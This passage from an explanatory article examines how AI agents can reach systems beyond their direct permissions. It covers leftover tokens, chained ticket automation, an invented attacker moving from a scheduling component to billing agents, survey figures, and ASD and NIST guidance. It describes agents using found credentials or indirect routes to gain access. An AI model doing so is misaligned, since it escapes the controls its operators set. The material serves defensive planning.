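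This matters for the cut that costs 5, because that cut relies on a person to stop harmful requests from reaching H. If the company doubted its reviewers, it could take away H's power to change who holds P. Removing H–P and T–B would cost 33, and most of that would come from staff having to make those changes themselves.

### What companies do now

1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they were not approved to access. Forty percent of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

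These results suggest that many companies don't control even direct access well, and they make forgotten copies of tokens like T more plausible. But the survey measured what staff knew or believed about their agents, not what a graph search would find. Staff who don't know about the token route can't report it, so the survey could understate what agents reach through chains. A third of developers who used agents also said their company had suffered a breach or security incident linked to non-human accounts with too many privileges, which include accounts for ordinary programs as well as AI agents.

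Attack-path mapping does analyse chains. SpecterOps sells a tool for Microsoft's agent platforms that combines settings a configuration review would show separately, and follows them through other systems. For example, anyone with a link may be able to use a public agent that reaches company data under its maker's identity. One team may have approved the public access and another the maker's connection, without either seeing that the combination opens a route to the data.

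The tool includes only relationships that SpecterOps can confirm, and leaves out some others, including who shares a connection, until it can collect them reliably. This is sensible for ranking repairs, since false paths waste time. But it is a problem for setting a limit, because a missing arrow can make P look safe. A company applying the strict standard should treat an uncertain arrow as present until someone shows that it isn't.

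SpecterOps also says that the tool doesn't read credentials or the secrets in Microsoft's key stores. That is a reasonable precaution for a tool with such wide access, but a company would need to add the results of a secret scan for the graph to include a token like T. SpecterOps describes using the graph to rank paths and remove their causes, not to calculate a minimum cut.

### What official guidance requires

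The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It says each agent should have its own identity and only the privileges its task requires. It also says people should approve high-impact actions, and that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance recommends regular audits of changes to identities and privileges.

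It also warns that agents may combine tools or actions in sequences nobody anticipated, and that analysing each component separately is not enough. In one invented scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer-support agent, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

For such problems, the guidance proposes threat modelling and System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and examines how interactions between parts of a system could cause them. A careful team might well find the ticket route this way. But the guidance doesn't advise companies to compute everything a credential can reach, or to withhold the credential until they have closed every route to a forbidden outcome.

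The guidance does not tell organisations to "know exactly what that agent can reach" before granting access, although Kovalsky calls this its core instruction. Some of the guidance's advice would still be hard to follow without knowing this. For example, it says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Repairing code and commenting on tickets may look low-risk to someone who has checked only agent A's direct permissions.

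NIST's recent work mostly covers identity and direct access. It notes that companies can already issue tightly limited tokens, but that moving to newer access systems doesn't automatically end overly broad access. According to @IT, NIST also warns that agents may find credentials left in a company's systems and use them to gain more access, which is how the token route begins. It mainly recommends granting narrower permissions, based on what the agent does and how much risk the company accepts. In September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers.

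*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. As reported, the principles don't require companies to trace permission chains either.

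A company could follow much of this advice and still leave the ticket route open. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. Applying this to T would close the token route. But even if A had its own identity, minimal permissions and a credential that expired every hour, H could still act on A's comments.

NIST may soon have a good opportunity to test this. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that NIST plans to demonstrate agent identity and authorisation in a software-development environment, the kind of environment A works in. The demonstration could include an old token and another team's ticket automation, to show whether controls on the agent's own access are enough to keep it out of the live systems.
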